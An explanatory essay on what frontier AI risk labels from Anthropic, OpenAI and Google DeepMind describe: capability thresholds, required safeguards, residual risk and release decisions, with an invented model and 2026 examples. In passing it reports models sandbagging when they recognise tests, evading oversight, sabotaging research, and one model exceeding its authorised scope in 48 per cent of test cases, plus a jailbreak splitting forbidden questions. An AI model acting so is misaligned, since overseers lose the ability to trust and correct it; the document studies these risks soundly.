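# What frontier AI risk labels describe: the model, its safeguards or its deployment

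## Three labelling schemes and the questions a label can answer

AI companies apply frontier AI risk labels to their most capable models when those models might help someone cause very large-scale harm, or might cause it themselves. The main labels are Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on), OpenAI's High and Critical capability, and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels (CCLs). Each company defines its labels in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The companies wrote these policies for themselves, but regulation in California, New York and the European Union now builds on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

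A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what such models can do. Google DeepMind uses the term for its own most powerful models, so the models it covers change as the company releases new ones. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Safeguards are the measures that keep a capable model from doing harm. Some protect the weights against theft. Others apply while people use the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, screening its answers or checking who the user is. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without this second group of safeguards, which is why Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the security of the weights separately.

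Deployment means putting a model to use, including use by a company's own staff, who may work with it for months before any customer does. In August 2026, Anthropic's researchers were heavily using an unreleased model, more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Internal use carries risks too. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind would extend its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that can greatly speed up AI research.

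All three frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a framework calls for stronger protection.

### The three schemes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research in fields such as AI. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of safeguards, though until October 2024 the term also named classes of models. ASL-3 includes classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content), controls on access to the model's weights, and rewards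 for outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still divided each level into a deployment standard, against misuse of a deployed model, and a security standard, against theft of its weights.

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning an AI system's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has a High threshold, for abilities that widen existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that open new ones. Severe harm here means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model gets a separate label in each area, so it can be High in biology and below both thresholds in self-improvement. In a separate document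 on its legal duties, issued in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and released version 3.1 in April 2026. Its critical capability levels (CCLs) mark the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nothing were done to reduce that risk. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. The company sets an alert threshold a little below each CCL to identify models that may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

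### Four statements

A reader who sees one of these labels on a model may take it to mean that the model can do something dangerous, that it needs a certain protection, that it has that protection, or that its developer is allowed to release it. Which of these does each company's label mean, and which does a reader have to establish from other evidence?

A capability finding describes what the model can do. The company concludes that the model has reached a threshold, that it has not, or that the company cannot rule it out. OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a score set in advance to indicate that the model may have crossed the threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees, which can ask for a deeper study by human experts and then judges on all the evidence. A test score alone therefore does not decide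 the finding, and sometimes even the full evidence is inconclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A company in that position may make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as if it had reached the threshold.

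The framework sets the required safeguards, and the same finding can lead to different requirements. For a High finding in biology, OpenAI requires security controls and, before any outside use, safeguards against misuse, while for a High finding in AI self-improvement it requires only the security controls. After a Critical finding in any area, the requirement applies during the model's development, whether or not the company plans a release. Companies also differ in how firmly they commit to safeguards. Anthropic now separates the protections it plans to maintain on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry, and declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Google recommends a level of security for each CCL but may judge that a lower one is adequate.

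The safeguards assessment is a further judgement about whether the protections in place are good enough. It needs its own evidence from attempts to trick the model into helping, break-in tests on the company's computers, and records of past misuse. OpenAI gathers this evidence in a Safeguards Report. Its Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the protection insufficient and propose other conditions. Google requires a safety case for models that have reached a CCL. A safety case is a written argument, open to checking, that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its released models and some internal ones, so its fullest assessment does not come with each launch.

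The release decision makes a model available to particular users under particular conditions. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only recommends, and the company's leadership decides (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision and weigh benefits as well as risks. At Google, the assessment and the permission are more closely linked, because outside deployment can begin only after a governance body has found the remaining risk acceptable. That finding permits a launch but does not require one. Companies can also hold back whole groups of models. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco,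 *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is the risk that remains with them. Capability tests provide evidence about inherent risk. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. A model can produce a dangerous result on such a test even if the public product refuses nearly all of the same requests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues more generally that the safeguards developers choose, and how they test them, determine whether people can misuse an AI system for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

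Residual risk is harder to assess because it depends on more than the model and its safeguards. Google's factors include how well the protections work, how widely the company deploys the model, how often people have tried that kind of misuse before, and what other public models offer. Because of the last factor, Google can count its own deployment as adding less risk if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker protection, even though Google's model hasn't changed. Residual risk can also rise suddenly if someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards, which brings the stolen model's risk back close to the inherent level. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

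OpenAI's first framework used the same words to grade a model's risk before and after mitigation, so "high" could describe a model with its safeguards or without them. The company could deploy only models whose score after mitigation was "medium" or below, according to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The 2025 version dropped "low" and "medium" and kept "high" and "critical" as names for levels of capability.

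### An invented model

Suppose a company builds a model called Heron. The company's framework has a single threshold, which a model reaches if it gives a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a known biological weapon. When a model reaches the threshold, the company must tightly secure its weights immediately. The framework also requires filters that withstand attempts to trick them, but these only have to be in place before anyone outside the company uses the model.

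In March, testers switch off Heron's refusals and set volunteers to work on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Volunteers with Heron get much further than volunteers with a search engine, and the company concludes that Heron has reached the threshold. The capability finding is positive, yet the filters are not required, because only the company's own engineers use the model. (Google's framework works this way for misuse: its deployment safeguards are a condition of external deployment and not of internal use.)

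In May the company plans a public launch, which makes the filters mandatory. The specialists it hires to attack them get through in an afternoon by splitting a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces. The safeguards assessment is negative, so Heron stays unreleased. The label "above the threshold" is still true of Heron in May, but it doesn't mean that Heron is properly protected or that the public can use it.

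By July the engineers have rebuilt the filters, the specialists have failed for three weeks in a row, and the company judges that the protection meets the requirement. It still postpones the launch because Heron repeatedly deletes customers' files, a fault unrelated to weapons. The company has therefore decided against release despite a positive safeguards assessment. In September, after the fault is repaired, it offers Heron only to a few hundred vetted laboratories.

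Between March and September, Heron's protection and the group of people who could use it changed, but its ability to help with a weapon and its inherent risk did not. A reader also can't infer the earlier statements from the later ones, because a company might install the filters before its tests are finished, or release a model that is below every threshold and needs no special filters.

OpenAI went through a similar sequence in 2026 with a real model, Astra, although it ended in a broad release. On 7 August the company said that it could not rule out Critical capability in cyberattacks, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, when the public could not yet use the model, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, that it needed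 stronger safeguards during development and before release, and that the safeguards the company had built were sufficient (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI released Astra two days later, describing it as both its first Critical model in cybersecurity and the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). On the same day it published a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. According to the card, the framework also required safeguards for internal use (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

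The table sorts the main terms in the current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by the statement to which each belongs.

| Company | What the model can do | What protection is required | Whether the protection is sufficient | Whether the release may go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability threshold crossed or not crossed | AI Safety Level, such as ASL-3 protections; planned mitigations | Risk Report, on the risk left after mitigations | Decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
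| OpenAI | High or Critical capability; Capabilities Report | Safeguards and security controls to the High standard; for Critical, safeguards during development too | Safeguards Report, reviewed by the Safety Advisory Group | Decision by OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold, tracked capability level or CCL reached | Security mitigations and deployment mitigations | Residual risk assessment, with a safety case at a CCL | Approval by a governance body before external deployment |

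## The case that a label describes the model

Read literally, a label such as "High" or "CCL reached" records what a model could do, or help someone to do, if nothing restricted it. On this reading, the invented model Heron qualified for its label in March, when only engineers could use it, and the company's later changes to its filters and customer list did not affect whether the label was true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both built their schemes around levels of capability. When Google published the first version of its framework in May 2024, it described the framework's focus as severe risks "at the model level". METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies lists capability thresholds as one common element, and weight protection and deployment measures as separate ones.

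### High and Critical

OpenAI calls an ability High if it widens existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it opens new ones. OpenAI defines both levels more concretely for each area.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat through connected equipment, with no human intervening |
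| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal alone |
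| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

Every cell describes something that a model can do or bring about. Filters, locks on the weights and customers appear not in the cells but in the requirements that follow from a finding. A High finding in cybersecurity requires the same security controls, and the same kind of safeguards before release, as one in biology. Large-scale use inside the company then requires a further set of safeguards, against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm without a user asking it to.

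A Critical finding requires safeguards earlier, during development. When OpenAI wrote these rules in April 2025, it had no Critical model and had not specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard. It committed to halting further development of any model that reached the threshold until it had specified them, and it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that Astra had met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity still linked to the 2025 update of the framework.

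### Critical capability levels, tracked levels and alert thresholds

Google likewise defines its critical capability levels by the risk that a model may pose "absent mitigation measures". To set one, the company traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for them. The CCL for cybersecurity, Cyber uplift level 1, is the point at which a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. (Uplift is the extra ability that somebody gains from the model. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a model can add to it by making a disaster worse or by making one likelier.)

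Google has defined two tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. The tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of an attack with these weapons. The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness covers models that understand their own circumstances and can get round basic oversight so well that, without further precautions, Google could not rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

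An alert threshold is set a little below a CCL, so a model can cross it without reaching the CCL. When a model crosses the threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. If the model is far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

Google deems a model's risk acceptable for both development and deployment if the model has reached no CCL and no tracked level, because it should lack the capabilities to contribute much to the harms in question. If the model has reached one of these levels, that finding alone doesn't determine whether it can be released, and it leads to an assessment of the safeguards. So for a model below every level, a description of the model is close to a verdict on its deployment, at least for the risks the framework covers.

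### From a threat scenario to a finding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an association of AI developers, separates three tasks: setting a threshold, determining whether a model has reached it, and deciding which safeguards are sufficient. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes in some detail how the company carried out the second task for a model it assessed in November 2025.

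Google began with a threat scenario. For cybersecurity, it studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous fifteen years, including ransomware, state espionage and self-spreading worms. It divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final damage, and asked one or two specialists per case what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. If one phase takes 40 per cent of an attack's budget and AI can do half of the work, the attacker saves a fifth of the total, before paying for the AI. Google needs such estimates to connect test scores to harm because nobody can test directly whether a model would cause a catastrophe.

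The early warning tests came next, and they measure the skills the scenario requires. Google and an outside firm had developed 50 challenges in reconnaissance, building attack tools, using them, and staying hidden. Twelve count as hard, meaning they suit an experienced professional, and each of these tests a single difficult task, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Google expected this set to become too easy for models, so it commissioned 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. In these, the model must find its way in, exploit a flaw, map the network and exploit another flaw, in sequence.

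To learn what an attacker could achieve, a company also has to draw out the model's full ability. Google's testers put Gemini 3 Pro inside a program that prompted it to make and revise plans, and let it run commands and scripts and search the web. For the same purpose, OpenAI uses its most capable settings and the version that rarely refuses, because a refusal would look like an inability.

Google let the model make between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time therefore has about an 18 per cent chance of solving the challenge in 10 attempts and a 98 per cent chance in 200. This is a fair way to measure the danger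 from an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the danger from an attacker who would be exposed by a single failure.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 older hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut. Google's specialists read the records of those attempts and counted both as solved because they judged that the model could probably have solved them without the shortcuts. It completed none of the 13 newer challenges from end to end.

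These scores are compatible, because an attack in stages fails if any one stage fails. A model that gets through each of four stages half the time completes the whole sequence in one of every 16 attempts on average. With ten attempts at each of 13 such challenges, it would almost certainly complete at least one, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero suggests that it gets through some stages much less than half the time.

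In the last step, Google's cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold but had not reached the CCL. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. It called the results on the newer challenges preliminary, although the conclusion that the model had not reached the CCL depended on them, because the model had solved nearly all of the older challenges. The label is also coarse. Gemini 2.5 Pro had met an alert threshold for the same CCL without reaching the CCL, so the same label covers a generation of models that solved half of the hard challenges and a successor that solved nearly all of them.

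"Not reached" is generally a weaker claim than "reached". One success demonstrates an ability, but a failure may come from poor tools, too few attempts, or a model that underperforms on purpose because it has recognised a test. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. If a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI's framework calls for a test method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score. Google adds a safety margin and has a separate designation for models when it cannot rule out that they have reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

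### The findings of 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro was described, like its predecessor, as meeting the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not reaching the critical capability level (CCL), according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published documents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) separates the capability assessments for weapons and cyberattacks from the tests of the safeguards against misuse. Those tests measure how much dangerous use the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its restrictions. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that some components of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved.

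OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra meets its highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, Critical. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found such flaws in a web browser and in an operating system's kernel (the core program that controls the computer) and built working exploits. This is better evidence than solved exercises, because nobody had planted the flaws or prepared a solution. But the definition of the threshold covers many critical systems, not just a browser and a kernel, so the designation must also depend on a judgement about the rest of the evidence.

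Standard tests can no longer add much to that judgement. Astra scored 100 per cent on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the benchmark cannot measure further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November for the next versions of the model family, groups its evaluations by threshold. Biology has separate sets for High and Critical, the cybersecurity evaluations inform the Critical assessment, and the self-improvement evaluations inform the High assessment. The card covers safeguards in a separate part.

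Even if the High and Critical labels describe the model, they cover only its abilities and leave out its inclinations. For Astra's release, OpenAI tested whether models exceed their authorised scope when they face a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the public product's safeguards, while Astra never did. In this test, OpenAI's first model rated Critical in cybersecurity therefore behaved better than its less capable predecessor.

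### Why the label leaves safeguards out

Safeguards can fail, and people can remove them. Suppose a company rates a model "medium" because its filters work well, and a thief then copies the weights and runs them without filters. The theft makes the rating badly wrong, even though the model itself is unchanged. A label for the model's underlying ability would have stayed accurate. It would also have been more useful before the theft, because the company could have used it to decide how carefully to guard the weights.

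A label that took safeguards into account would also undermine itself. The capability finding determines which safeguards the company must have, so if good safeguards lowered the label, the company would no longer have to keep them. It could then switch off the filters that the lower label depended on.

The same independence is useful during a release, when the set of users can change within days. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then, as it had announced, to paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers. Astra's capabilities in the hands of a determined attacker were the same at each stage, so one finding could apply to every stage while OpenAI reconsidered who should have access and what monitoring those users needed.

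OpenAI's framework of December 2023 scored a model's risk both before and after mitigation. A model could be "high" before its safeguards were applied and "medium" afterwards, and OpenAI used the second score to decide whether to release it. This avoided the circularity, because the first score recorded why the safeguards were needed and the second recorded their effect. But readers who saw "medium" without being told which score it was could not tell whether the model itself posed little danger or its safeguards were containing the danger.

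When OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in 2025, it explained that they had played no operational part in its preparedness work, and it stressed that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. The change gives readers a label that keeps its meaning when the safeguards change. A model stays High even after the company has built excellent filters for it, and the filters are still required.

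The old score after mitigation was useful, though. It summarized the residual risk, and the release rule referred to it directly, so an outsider who knew the score could check whether OpenAI had followed its own rule. The Safety Advisory Group now judges instead whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where it thinks them necessary, and this may tell a careful reader more than a one-word score did. But OpenAI no longer grades the risk that remains, and readers could mistake the label it does publish, High or Critical, for such a grade.

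### What the thresholds take from outside the model

Some of the definitions, chiefly those for biological and chemical weapons, refer to a kind of user as well as to the model. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns people with basic training, and Google's CCL for weapons concerns actors with low to medium resources. The choice of user affects the result, because the same model can help some people more than others. Google reports that outside specialists who tested Gemini 3 Pro on chemical and biological risks found that it might save time for technically trained users, but that it offered less trained users minimal help and sometimes made them worse off.

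Thresholds also need a baseline. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps the label stable. If OpenAI compared its models with whatever is freely available today, a competitor's release could move one of them below High. Cybersecurity has no fixed baseline for defences. OpenAI's High threshold mentions "reasonably hardened targets", and as defenders improve their systems, a model that could break into such a target one year may fail the next.

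Tests for harmful manipulation measure a model's effect on people. To test Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google recruited 610 participants online. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and the others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers then recorded how far opinions had moved and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A more stubborn group of participants, or better flashcards, could have produced a different result with the same model.

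By late 2025 Google had partly moved away from model-level assessment. The Gemini 3 Pro report says Google's updated methods more directly assess the additional harm to expect in the real world, "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation".

I think most of the case that a label describes the model survives, even though capability findings depend on the actors and baselines considered. A drug's toxicity depends on the dose and the patient's weight, but it is still a fact about the drug, and a childproof cap doesn't change it. Similarly, a capability finding is a fact about the model. It describes what people of a certain kind could do with the model that they could not do without it, regardless of the filters or who the customers are.

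The testing conditions are a bigger problem. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack simulated computer networks with a budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The model's performance was still improving when the budget ran out, and the institute expected more computing power to improve it further. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. Its score may therefore understate what a rich attacker could do with it and overstate what it would achieve against a well-defended company.

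The version tested can also differ from the version released. Google ran its full set of weapons tests on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It applied the conclusion to the released version after checks found no material change in capability and limited further tests gave no reason to repeat the full set. This practice is sensible, because repeating months of work for every small revision would be impractical. But the label then covers a group of similar versions, and its accuracy for the released version also depends on a judgement that the differences are unimportant.

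The finding can also depend on release plans. If OpenAI intends to publish a model's weights, its framework suggests that testers also retrain the model for the dangerous task, because outsiders could do the same. A significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it, can make the old Capabilities Report inapplicable even though the model is the same. So the finding concerns a model together with a kind of access to it. This is the best objection to reading the label as a statement about the model alone, and a company can answer it only by testing for the broadest access that anyone might get, including by theft.

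This reading fits worst where the threshold concerns AI research. A model reaches Google's CCL for acceleration when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" so much that progress is substantially faster than it was historically. This depends on how the model has been used, so two identical models could differ if only one had been put to use in AI development. Google may assess this CCL and the one for automating research by looking at its own progress as well as test results, because it does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into such research than it does. The finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration for Gemini 4 Argon is therefore partly about progress at Google.

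Google also expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows "rather than the model alone", and gives this as a reason against the most costly levels of security for the weights. This somewhat weakens the argument from theft, because someone who stole a model that had sped up Google's research would still lack the software, computers and working habits that had made it so productive.

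## The case that a label describes the safeguards

Anthropic's "ASL-3" describes the protections around a model, whereas OpenAI's "High" and Google's "CCL reached" describe what a model can do. ASL-3 gives only indirect evidence of a model's abilities, because a reader has to work out why the company applied those protections. Anthropic arrived at this meaning in stages.

### How the meaning of ASL changed

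In September 2023, Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for work with dangerous organisms. A table in version 1.0 of its policy listed, for each level, the dangerous capabilities of the models, the containment measures for storing their weights, and the deployment measures for using them, so each number stood for both a kind of model and the protections it called for. ASL-1 covered models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, which showed only early signs of dangerous abilities. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree.

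Anthropic explained in a footnote that it intended "ASL-N" to refer "primarily" to a set of safety measures, but found it useful to speak colloquially of an "ASL-3 model", meaning one whose capabilities merited ASL-3 measures but not yet ASL-4 measures. Readers who skipped the footnote had good reason to think the levels classified models, because the main text defined ASL-2 as a class of models, classified Claude 2 as ASL-2, and defined an ASL-3 model by what it could do, either immediately or after further work costing less than 1 per cent of its training cost.

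Another footnote in the same document already allowed a model's level to change while the model stayed the same. Anthropic measured risk against a baseline of existing tools and defences, so a model that first merited ASL-3 measures could later drop to ASL-2 if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere.

In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic stopped using "ASL" to refer to models. The changelog entry "ASL definition changed" says the term now refers only to groups of safeguards. Anthropic also introduced two new terms, Capability Threshold and Required Safeguards, because it wanted to match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model.

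The same revision shows why this helped. In 2023, a model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help would have counted as an ASL-3 model. By October 2024, Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protections, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. Under the new definition, Anthropic only had to remove one of the conditions for applying a set of safeguards, instead of redefining a class of models as the old definition would have required.

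*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's account of how it first put the ASL-3 standard into practice, still refers to protecting "ASL-3 models" and to an "ASL-3 capabilities threshold". Both phrases are incorrect by Anthropic's own glossary. Since 2024, the level has described the protections, which a model can need or run under and a threshold can require.

### Why the numbers do not name classes of model

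Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, is the clearest evidence that an ASL number does not identify a class of models. Anthropic gave its capability thresholds numbers of their own, and these did not always match the numbers of the safeguards. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and AI R&D for AI research and development.)

| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
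|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 deployment standard and ASL-3 security standard |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Anthropic expected to require both ASL-4 standards |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard, and a written case on misalignment |
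| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the pace at which AI models improve | At least the ASL-4 security standard; Anthropic also expected to require a written case |

A model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold needed only the security half of ASL-3, despite the 4 in the threshold's name, and its protection against misuse by customers could stay at ASL-2. A model that crossed CBRN-3 needed both halves. It would be hard to say which of the two was "the ASL-3 model", since they shared a security standard but could do different things and needed different protection against misuse.

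The requirements differed because filters on a public product can stop a customer from getting help with a weapon but do little about a model that pursues its own goals while working inside the company. For the second danger, Anthropic required what it called an affirmative case, a document not covered by any ASL number. In it, the company had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level, using evidence about the model's abilities, its alignment and the monitoring in place.

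The safeguards required for a model could also depend on other companies' behaviour. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic said it might lower its Required Safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered them, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In 2023, Anthropic had excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid a race to the bottom. Under the later footnote, a model could move to a weaker standard because of events at a competitor, even if its own abilities had not changed.

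Since the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic has used the levels even more narrowly. It explains in an appendix to version 3.4 that it keeps the term for the protections it now maintains for existing models. For future models, it no longer lists controls by level, an approach it came to consider too rigid. Instead, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk and which attackers that argument should cover. The thresholds are no longer numbered. The former CBRN-3 threshold has lost its radiological and nuclear parts and now has the heading "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production".

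For a model that reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The next weapons threshold covers models that can substitute for the few hundred specialists in the world who could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. For these models, Anthropic plans protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, and advice to governments on detecting such threats early. Models on either side of this second threshold could therefore run under ASL-3 protections. In 2025, Anthropic expected its next weapons threshold, which it defined differently then, to trigger ASL-4.

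At this point, Anthropic recommends more protection across the whole industry, including security at roughly the fourth level of a scale by the research organisation RAND. It does not promise to reach that on its own. The "ASL-3" label can therefore stay the same while the model becomes more dangerous and the gap widens between the protections Anthropic has and those it thinks everyone should have. A reader who treated the label as a danger rating would miss both changes.

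### What the ASL-3 standards demand

The deployment standard in version 2.2 requires protections that withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability. To show this, Anthropic has to map the ways an attacker could use the product to cause a catastrophe, build several layers of defence so that one can catch what another misses, and have testers attack the result. It must also find and repair breaches quickly, and decide in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk. It needs rules for trusted users, who may receive a version with fewer safeguards if other controls compensate. The same criteria apply where the model runs on a business partner's computers.

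The standard allows for some attacks to succeed. Testers must show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, and help counts as dangerous only if it greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm compared with other available tools. The standard practically rules out publishing the weights. Anthropic notes that the tests may then be impossible to pass, because outsiders could easily retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

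The security standard requires strong protection of the model's weights against most attackers, using measures such as encryption, tight limits on access, checks on the software and hardware used in development, and traps for intruders. Independent experts must test the defences. Anthropic expected the standard to require the work of roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.

"Most attackers" includes political hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with the resources of a state and the skill to devise new kinds of attack. Anthropic justified excluding them by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The policy therefore called for a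 follow-up assessment to confirm that a model running under ASL-3 did not need ASL-4. The label refers to a set of safeguards, but those safeguards are adequate only if the model's capabilities are below a certain limit.

Anthropic counts employees as potential thieves, but version 2.2 excludes "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore leaves out the employees best placed to steal a model. Previously, Anthropic had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

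In the changelog, Anthropic says its weapons scenarios involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It argues that a widely known jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights, which only a few employees could carry out. In its scenarios for automated research, the harm generally comes from sabotage by the AI system itself, and stolen weights play little part. The argument about weapons seems weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because a single theft would then give everyone a model without safeguards.

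### Risk groups and biosafety levels

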